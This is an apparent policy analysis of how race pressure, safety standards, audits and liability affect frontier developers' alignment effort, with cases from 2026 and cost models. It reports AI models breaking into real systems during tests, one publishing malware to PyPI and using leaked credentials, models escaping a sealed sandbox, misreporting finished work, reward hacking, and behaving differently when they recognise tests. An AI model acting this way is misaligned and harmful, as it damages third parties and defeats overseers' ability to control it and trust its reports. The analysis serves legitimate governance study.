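### A promise to pause

The clearest case of race pressure is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace,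 and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic would still delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In July, a later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had an appendix on competitors.

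In the previous section's threshold model, a developer had a fixed willingness to pay, $W$. Anthropic has now published a version of $W$ that depends on other companies. This $W$ is high when Anthropic is well ahead or when all the other companies are being careful, but Anthropic does not promise any particular delay when a reckless rival is close behind. This resembles the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model.

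However, Anthropic has changed only a stated intention. According to the policy, the situation Anthropic fears had not yet arisen, so no one can point to a model that the company would have held back under the old rule and released under the new one. The old promise may also have been weaker than it looked. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the development of the new policy, notes that the company could always revise its commitments, and had warned in the earlier policy that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. He doubts that such a policy would have made any frontier company stop for long.

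Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) attributes the change to a political climate hostile to regulation and to tests that couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic couldn't confidently claim that they were safe, but the results didn't show that the danger was high either.

Karnofsky describes an effect of the old promise that its supporters may not have expected. Declaring a model past one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company into a very costly pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were not past them. He doesn't believe this led the company to make any unreasonable decisions. But in general, a strict promise that raises $W$ also gives a developer a motive to keep $\hat{T}$, its own estimate of the tax, low. Someone with no stake in the answer would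 be a better judge of $\hat{T}$.

### When cheap precautions fail

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a model has to find secret information on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed.

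In the most serious case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public site where programmers download most Python code. Fifteen systems installed it. Mythos 5 then used credentials that one of them leaked to get into a real security company's database.

At one level this is a plain failure of institutional competence. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet, as everyone intended. Checking a connection before a test takes very little time or money, so it's hard to blame race pressure for the omission, or to see how a greater willingness to delay a product would have prevented it. Anthropic was also slow to detect the incidents. A letter from the office of U.S. Rep. Casar points out that Anthropic did not begin reviewing its records until two days after OpenAI had disclosed a similar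 failure. The letter says the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, but a January case that Anthropic identified in August had gone unnoticed for about seven.

The models' behaviour was a separate problem. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, but it has since withdrawn that judgement. When its researchers went back to points in the Mythos 5 run and added clearer evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. A different model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it because it assumed the attack was part of the exercise.

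Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of being simulated with signs of being real. It has since added one, but it calls building tests that predict real-world behaviour in general an open research problem. This limit is technical, because a company willing to spend unlimited time on testing would still not know which unusual situation to test next.

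In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause of the original behaviour, but it found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning that went with it. This appears to be another case of more effort improving alignment.

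Every test result is harder to interpret because models may recognise that they are being tested. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. They might behave well if the danger were real, or they might mistake the real world for a simulation, as Mythos 5 repeatedly did. A model might also behave better than usual because it recognises a test, so a falling rate of bad behaviour could mean only that it had become better at recognising tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any method that made a model more likely to recognise an evaluation. That helps, but it relies on being able to tell when a model has recognised one, and models don't always write down everything that influences them.

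OpenAI had disclosed a different kind of failure. During an evaluation, its models escaped from a sealed test environment by using a vulnerability that nobody had known about. This became known as the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts many of the world's public AI models. A checklist would have caught the mistake that left Anthropic's test environment open, but it can't include an unknown vulnerability. OpenAI's case is therefore closer to a technical limit, although more layers of defence might have contained the damage. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed the OpenAI incident.

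Another lapse at Anthropic concerns misuse rather than misalignment, but it is an unusually clear case of a company being willing to take a precaution and failing to carry it out fully. Anthropic had built filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons, and had been deploying models with them since May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters then stayed off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. Anthropic had already paid to develop the filters and accepted the inconvenience of using them with customers, but it failed to run them in one of the places where it should have.

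Apart from the pause pledge, where the company itself cites competition, the failures in these cases mostly came from people missing things or from tests that couldn't reveal what developers needed to know, not from companies knowingly skipping work because of rivals. Competition could still have caused some of them, since people in a hurry make more mistakes. But a policy that only gave developers more time would leave many of these faults in place unless someone used the time to look for them.

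Developers did make more effort once the danger was visible. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its internal ones, and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It had begun a larger effort in April, when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. The company says it did this because its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. None of this required a law, which supports the view that companies will respond to danger unprompted. But the July pauses followed real break-ins, and a company can't count on getting a warning it can survive before something worse happens.

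### How large could the effect be?

In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture, Christiano said he expected alignment to receive between 5% and 50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. He expected concern about the risks to delay development by three to six months if they looked significant but rather subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario of the kind that worried him most.

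Alfour expected a share of 1% to 5%, and didn't think the share was the main issue. He argued that funders find it very hard to tell which alignment work is good, so a lot of concern could produce very little useful research. He also thought it would be hard to distinguish spending on alignment from spending to save face after a small accident.

The interruptions Anthropic reports for 2026 were much shorter than even the shorter of Christiano's delays. The company discarded three days of training, froze changes to its environments for about a month and suspended the riskier ones for several weeks. Each of these affected one part of development, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of them postponed a release. Christiano hoped for long delays in response to much more alarming evidence than anything seen so far, such as a demonstration that AI systems would behave well until they could overpower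 their overseers. Anthropic's experience therefore doesn't refute him, but his prediction about how people would respond is still untested.

The available spending figures aren't enough to decide between them. Anthropic gives the number of engineers it moved but not the share of its investment that goes to alignment. Those engineers went to work on security, reliability and privacy. That may well have been the right priority, but counting them as alignment staff would be the mistake Alfour warned about.

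Alfour doubted that alignment researchers could get good feedback on their progress. Christiano replied that they could almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory and measure whether they were reducing it. He seems to have been right, since Chen and colleagues have now done so, as has Anthropic with its 80 flawed environments. Christiano also expected such measurements to provide some evidence about whether a much more capable system would try to seize power, but nobody has shown that yet.

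Estimates of what more effort would achieve are personal guesses. One forum commenter put the risk of an AI takeover at about 50%, falling to 5% if developers did a very good job on huge amounts of fairly ordinary machine-learning research at the time when it mattered. The commenter thought this would take some conceptual work but no deep new theory of how minds work, and would be much easier with powerful AI systems to experiment on. They didn't think a developer could get the same result by spending a billion dollars now, because the research is hard to check and to expand quickly.

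Another participant in the exchange replied that a 90% reduction couldn't be right. They argued that the techniques would tend to work or fail together, so trying many of them would give less protection than it might seem, and that much of the danger would come from mistakes in carrying out the plan. The incidents of 2026 provide some support for the second objection. Christiano also estimated a tenfold reduction from very good, internationally coordinated scaling policies, but two people choosing the same round number is only weak evidence that it is right.

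Even if the commenter is right, the benefit depends on where one starts. Suppose that extra effort multiplies the odds of success by a constant. A fall in risk from 50% to 5% takes the odds of success from 1:1 to 19:1, so the multiplier is 19. This is what the same effort would do for people who start with different estimates:

| Risk before | Risk after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 84% | 15 points |
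| 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| 5% | 0.3% | 4.7 points |

Effort helps most when success is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Karnofsky thinks we are in that middle range, where things could go many different ways and every bit of improvement counts. He contrasts this with the view that we are doomed without a miracle, on which ordinary improvements to research, security or monitoring hardly matter. But the constant multiplier is only an assumption. If alignment depends on a single missing idea, additional effort might make no difference for years, then a large difference once someone has the idea.

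Tracking effort and risk over time would be a misleading way to replace the guesses. More capable models are more dangerous and also give a company more reason to work on safety, so effort and risk can rise together even if the effort is helping. For example, Anthropic did a great deal of safety work in the first half of 2026, and in August it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reports, but that doesn't necessarily mean the work failed.

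A better comparison would follow the same model through development under stronger and weaker competition and have outsiders measure the result. No study has done this. Nearly all the figures from 2026 come from Anthropic or researchers connected with it, and describe systems that people can still contain and correct. METR has agreed to investigate the four break-ins with access to the company's staff and records, which should at least provide an outside account of what went wrong. The experiment with 80 flawed environments changed how carefully a model was trained, but did not test the effect of competition. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in response to competition, but nobody has measured whether its models are less aligned as a result.

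## How would safety standards and audits raise the effort put into alignment?

A safety standard that binds every frontier developer sets a minimum amount of safety work, so none can get ahead by doing less. Anthropic now promises to match its competitors' protections when it has strong evidence that all of them can show catastrophic risk is contained, and such a standard could help bring that about.

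An eight-week delay costs a company eight weeks of sales, and it may also lose customers to a rival that launches on time. A common standard protects the company's position because the rival has to wait too, though the company still loses the sales. OpenAI used this argument in November 2026, when it proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that it gave the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards.

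Smaller precautions can also take enough computing or time that a rival would gain by skipping them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI extended automated monitoring to much more of its models' activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, and stricter security rules delayed frontier research.

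A minimum does little if companies can secretly ignore it. Suppose that skipping the required work saves a company an amount $S$, that the chance of anyone noticing is $q$, and that discovery would cost the company $F$ in fines, lost contracts and reputation. A company that cares only about money will do the work when

$$qF \geq S$$

If skipping alignment work saves a company $40 million and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone will notice, being caught has to cost the company at least $400 million to deter it. An audit that raises the chance to 80% lowers that to $50 million. Audits increase effort mainly in this way, but they also reveal work that a well-meaning company didn't know it had missed.

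A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under a rule to stop if tests show danger, a developer can carry on after an inconclusive test like the ones Anthropic ran in biology. A developer that has to make a safety case must respond to an inconclusive test by finding better evidence or waiting. OpenAI applied a similar rule to itself in August 2026, when it held back its largest planned training run while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

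### One model, with and without a standard

Suppose a company plans to launch a model next week. In 6% of the long office tasks in its final tests, the model tells the user it has finished a step it skipped. The company's own limit is 1%. Its engineers train the model on a few hundred examples that resemble the failed tasks, repeat the same tests and get 0.8%. With no standard in place, the company launches on schedule.

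Now suppose a standard requires a safety case and lets an outside auditor run new tests. The company claims that the model misreports its work in fewer than 1% of long tasks. The auditor writes new tasks and finds a rate of 5%, because the extra training taught the model to be honest mainly on tasks like those in the original test. The company can't support its claim, so its engineers look for the cause and find that one training environment rewarded reports of finished work without checking whether the work was finished. They fix the environment, retrain the model and test it again, which delays the release by about eight weeks. The auditor's next set of tasks gives a rate of 0.7%.

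In the threshold model, the audit corrected $\hat{T}$, the company's estimate of how much work remained, and the safety case requirement raised $W$, how long the company was prepared to wait. Neither change would have been enough alone. The company might have launched despite learning of the 5% rate if it hadn't needed a safety case, and even a patient company would have had no reason to wait if it still trusted the 0.8% figure.

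OpenAI did something similar in September 2026, when it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the decision followed from the model's behavior in internal tests. The model was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because users would not have liked the model. OpenAI therefore had both commercial and safety reasons to scrap the release, so we can't infer from this case what it would do with a deceptive model that customers loved.

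Tests before release can also miss the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. A standard that required only the original tests would have let the model through. The standard would also have needed a rule about what developers must do when they discover a new kind of failure.

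### What the laws require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first of its kind in the United States. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. The table compares California's text, from AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), with the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The bill's penalties and main dates match those in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* for the signed Act.

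| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Annual revenue over $500 million | The same |
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |
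| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws cover misalignment, at least on paper. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few kinds of behaviour, including "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A large developer must also describe in its framework how it manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. This matters because a misaligned model could do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

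New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, defines the risk in nearly the same words and also includes evasion of control. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, since developers of frontier models will operate in all of them. If so, the states have partly established the common minimum, though only for companies that do business in the United States.

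The reporting requirements are much narrower. California counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. On a plain reading, Anthropic did not have to report that Mythos 5 broke into a real security company's database, because nobody was hurt and the model wasn't trying to deceive Anthropic. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment, but it isn't clear that using an unknown software vulnerability amounts to deception. A regulator that relied on mandatory reports might therefore have learned about both incidents from the news.

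A more basic limit is that these laws make a developer publish a plan and follow it, but don't set a level of safety that the plan must reach. Under SB 53, the company chooses its own danger thresholds and how it will respond when a model crosses one, and its framework has to describe both. It can also weaken them later, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The legislature wrote that it intended to create more transparency, and that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

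Still, requiring a company to follow its own safety plan can increase effort. A company that has promised to test every model for deception now risks a fine if it skips the test before a hurried launch, and another if it lies about having run it. But every promise also becomes a possible violation, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to make the plan vague.

Whistleblowers can raise the chance of discovery even before an audit. California forbids developers to retaliate against employees responsible for safety risks who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must give them an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates. Amendments to the bill removed this protection for contractors. According to a California Legislature analysis, the same amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of internal models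 from public view.

The fine is small compared with what a developer can gain. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in almost $1.4 million a day, so one violation costs less than a day's revenue, and the largest developers earn many times more. Fines for separate violations could add up, and a public case brought by the attorney general would embarrass a company before customers and investors. But a developer that considered only the fine would rarely delay a launch.

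Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must have people who understand frontier model safety and access to the unredacted documents it reasonably needs. It can't have a financial stake in the developer, and its pay can't depend on what it finds. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

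In the hypothetical case, the auditor wrote new tests and found that the model was still misreporting its work. The Illinois auditor instead checks whether the company substantially followed the law and assesses its internal controls. A company with a weak framework could get a clean report by following it perfectly, but the audit would catch a company that had promised good tests and never run them. The audit is also annual, so it's better suited to examining how a company works than to judging a particular model. OpenAI, for example, had a candidate to succeed GPT-6 Astra within a month of launching it.

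The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a level of safety. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which lists loss of control among four risks that signatories must assess. Signatories also agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable, although they write the criteria themselves. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of such models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, enough to change a decision about a launch date.

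### Company frameworks and OpenAI's safety cases

Developers wrote most of the detailed requirements they work under today. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A system that reaches "High" must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. These levels apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework lists deliberate underperformance, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication only as areas for research, so finding that a model is good at undermining its safeguards would not by itself trigger any fixed requirement.

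The scope of OpenAI's safety planning seems to have widened once there were laws to satisfy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to both the Californian and the European rules, applies risk assessment to deployed models and in some cases to internal ones, "with respect to risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The wording is almost identical to that of California's SB 53. This is some evidence that even a law about publishing plans can get a company to plan for misalignment, though it doesn't show whether anybody at OpenAI trained a model differently as a result.

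In September 2026, OpenAI went beyond these frameworks and published guidelines for making a safety case before and during frontier training. Under them, staff and AI systems would review training data for flaws that reward cheating. The developer would track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and stop the run if the rate passed a set threshold. Automated graders would not see a model's reasoning, so a company couldn't repeat Anthropic's mistake of accidentally training on it. The developer would store records of its agents' actions where nobody could later alter them, and a live monitor would pause a run when it detected serious misbehaviour.

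The guidelines also cover how a company makes decisions. Mowshowitz's outline includes written dissents, a statement of the remaining risks, approval by senior leaders, investigation of incidents, and public disclosure afterwards. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve a run, and all three work for the company that wants the run to continue. Mowshowitz would add the board to the approvers, and would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement on current practice but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

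The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, and that the company described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI had put some of this into practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases, wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. It adds that these requirements slow the company's releases.

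That is the result a standard should produce, and OpenAI reached it without a law requiring it. But it did so after a break-in that embarrassed it around the world, and it can relax its own rules if a competitor overtakes it. In June, OpenAI proposed making such rules common by having Congress turn the three states' laws into a federal framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. A body run by the companies could agree on good tests quickly, but it would still need a way to deal with a member that failed them or a developer that never joined.

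### Writing a standard for something nobody can measure

A safety standard has to refer to something an inspector can check, such as the thickness of a beam in a building. There is no comparable measurement of whether an AI system is trying to do what its developers intend. If the standard refers to a test, companies will work to pass the test, which may be easier than aligning the system.

A law can make a developer willing to wait longer and still make the outcome worse if it replaces a good estimate of the work needed with a bad one. Suppose a system needs three months of alignment work, and the developer knows this and is willing to wait exactly that long. Without the law, the developer aligns the system. Now suppose a law raises its willingness to wait to 12 months but also makes a certain test the official proof of safety. The engineers learn to pass the test in two months, everyone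 takes this as a sign that the work is done, and the developer releases the system one month too early.

Even an honest test has trouble with rare failures. If a model fails in a fraction $p$ of tasks, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent tasks without failing is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, an auditor therefore needs about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

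tasks with no failures at all. Three hundred are enough to rule out a rate of 1%. To rule out one failure in a million, the auditor needs about three million, and people may well give a widely used model that many tasks in a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model can't tell them apart, and models now often recognise tests.

OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 had a version of this problem. It would set the shared thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its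 internal code. Perplexity also measures capability rather than alignment, so it can help decide when a developer owes the public more evidence of alignment but can't provide that evidence.

OpenAI's first threshold would test whether developers can monitor their models reliably. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. Monitoring is a sensible place to begin, because measuring how often monitors catch known misbehaviour is easier than determining a model's actual goals. But OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so the standard would be weakest for the systems where it matters most.

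*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses four ways in which work on alignment could backfire and suggests remedies for each. Two of these problems bear directly on standards. One is a false sense of security, in which the people deciding whether to release a system believe it is better aligned than it is. The other is the "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to release it but too dangerous for everyone else. The table compares the report's main remedies with the two state laws.

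| Problem | Remedy from Guest and colleagues | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| False sense of security | Outside auditors assess how well a system is aligned | Illinois requires an outside audit, but of compliance |
| False sense of security | Developers can change or withdraw a release | Frameworks must cover the response to incidents; no explicit duty to be able to withdraw a model |
| Dangerous valley | A regulator can block a release through licensing | No such power |
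| Dangerous valley | Strong security keeps reckless groups from stealing models | Frameworks must cover the security of unreleased models |

None of these remedies depends on a single accurate measure of alignment. An outside auditor can look for faults that the developer had no wish to find and design tests that the developer hasn't seen. A company that offers its model through its own servers can cut off access when a fault appears, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Guest and colleagues also want researchers to state whether a technique is likely to keep working on more capable systems, so that success with current models doesn't falsely reassure people about future ones. They suggest that Microsoft may have done some good by releasing its badly behaved Bing chatbot in 2023 without using the available techniques to improve its behavior, since this drew attention to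 the problem without doing much harm.

Standards can also require good working practices, which are much easier to inspect than a model's intentions. Without any theory of alignment, an auditor can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet, whether anyone acted on a warning about a training environment, and whether a safety filter is on. Anthropic had problems with all three, including a filter that was off for eleven months. If an auditor had enforced a standard for these practices, it would have had a fair chance of catching the problems at low cost. It would have helped less with the way Mythos 5 reasoned in an unusual situation, because nobody had thought to test for that.

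Outside auditing works only if the auditor is free to give a bad report. Illinois forbids developers from tying an auditor's payment to the result, but the developer still chooses the firm and rehires it each year, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. Guest and colleagues suggest that government agencies could commission outside experts to assess developers' claims about their alignment research. If agencies also commissioned the audits, auditors would depend less on developers for work.

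Withdrawing a model also has limits. If a model misleads its users, the company can learn of it from complaints and switch the model off, but this doesn't help if the harm is irreversible or happens during training. This is one reason to require a safety case at several stages, as OpenAI now does, instead of only before release.

The most difficult problem with using standards to raise effort gradually is the dangerous valley, where a modest safety improvement leads a developer to release a system that is still too risky for society. Suppose a release would earn the developer 10 units and bring society a benefit worth 100, while a catastrophe would cost the developer 50 and society 10,000. The developer expects to gain from a release if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%, but society expects to gain only if it is below 1%. At 30%, the developer withholds the system. If a modest standard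 then leads the developer to reduce the chance to 10%, it releases the system, and society goes from no loss to an expected net loss of 900.

Reducing a system's risk can do harm only if the developer would otherwise have held the system back. If the developer would have released it anyway, reducing the risk from 30% to 10% is simply an improvement. Developers do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further and build later products from it. Making such a model pleasant to use may take less work than making it safe.

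A licence would close the gap if the regulator set the risk limit at 1% and refused any system above it. No state has created such a licence, and OpenAI is not asking for an international one. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the company said in September that its proposed international standards would not automatically lead to licensing or mandatory review before release. Licensing would also demand a lot of the regulator. Guest and colleagues warn that regulators can end up in the valley as well, and a regulator would have to estimate a 1% risk from the same imperfect tests that developers use. Unless it refuses approval when evidence is missing, it will approve much the same systems that developers would have released anyway.

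## Would liability for harm make developers spend more on alignment?

Licensing requires a regulator to judge how dangerous each AI system is before anybody uses it. Under liability, a developer can release what it likes, but people can sue it for the cost if its system injures them or destroys their property. A developer that expects this has a reason to do more alignment work before release, and nobody in government needs to know what that work should be.

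Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law, says the main advantage of liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to the companies (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*). He doubts that even the leading developers know how to build safe systems, and he expects Congress to know less. Under his proposals, a company could decide for itself whether to wait six months for better tools, and it would have to pay if it chose badly.

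Suppose a company plans to release an agent that handles payments for businesses. There is a 5% chance that the agent will cause $2 billion of losses to people who never agreed to deal with it. Eight more weeks of alignment work would cost the company $50 million and reduce the chance to 1%. If the company doesn't have to pay for the losses, it saves $50 million by skipping the work. If it does have to pay, the work reduces its expected damages by $80 million (4% of $2 billion), so it does the work.

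In the threshold model, liability raises the developer's willingness to pay:

$$W = B + \Delta p \times H$$

Here $B$ is what the alignment work is worth to the developer even without liability, for instance because it keeps customers happy. $H$ is the harm to others that the developer would have to pay for, and $\Delta p$ is how much the work reduces the chance of that harm. Weil told Filan that he thinks of liability as a "misalignment tax", which he hopes will be larger than the alignment tax.

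The calculation assumes that the victims win. If they could prove their case only half the time, the work would save the company only $40 million in expected damages, and the company would skip it. Whether the company does the work can therefore depend on how much victims have to prove.

### Does the victim have to show fault?

Under negligence law, which covers most accidents, a victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the victim only has to show that the defendant's activity caused the harm. American courts apply strict liability to a few unusual activities that are dangerous even when people do them carefully. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger as examples.

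If everybody knew how much care was enough, the two rules would lead to similar precautions, because a company could avoid paying for negligence by taking exactly that much care. But nobody knows how much alignment work is enough. To prove negligence, the victim of a misaligned system would have to identify something reasonable the developer could have done to prevent the harm, and there may be no known technique to point to. In Anthropic's break-ins of 2026, for example, it is easy to say that someone should have closed the internet connection, but much harder to say what would have made Mythos 5 reason differently.

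Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that courts ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to check similarly whether a developer used well-established alignment techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all. A strictly liable developer has to consider that second question itself, because it must pay for the harm even if it was careful.

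Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, disputes this in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that releasing a system despite a large remaining risk can itself be negligent. He cites a 1951 British case in which a judge wrote that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. He also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers claim instead that they took reasonable precautions.

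Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from a model's behaviour, to help victims who lack technical experts. If a model did something that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong had a person done it, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would remove much of the practical difference between the two rules, though the developer could still avoid liability by persuading the jury that it had been careful.

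Product liability doesn't reliably avoid the problem, though people often describe it as strict. When the complaint is about a product's design, courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury, which brings back the question of what the developer could have done. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), courts are also unsure whether AI models count as products. And as Ramakrishnan points out, product liability doesn't cover a model that the developer uses only internally and that escapes from its test environment, although negligence does.

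The cases now in court mostly concern chatbots. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and other harm. In one, according to Ramakrishnan, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

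If the allegation is true, it is an example of race pressure that is hard to see from outside. Lawyers look for such evidence because they have to prove fault and juries award more when a company has behaved badly. They would have less reason to look under strict liability. But the suits also show how far the courts are from dealing with misaligned agents. Axios's example of harm by an agent is an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class, and it allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. He thinks negligence can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

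### Harm that nobody can pay for

Both rules have a much bigger problem with catastrophes. A company can't pay out more than it has, so the threat of damages stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt it. If $A$ is the most the developer can pay, including any insurance, the formula becomes

$$W = B + \Delta p \times \min(H, A)$$

After human extinction, or a disaster that destroys the courts, the developer pays nothing at all.

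In an example from Ramakrishnan, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage. The table adds the cost of each programme to the damages a strictly liable developer should expect to pay, first if the developer could pay in full and then if it could lose only its $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total if it could pay in full | Total with $5 billion in assets |
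|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

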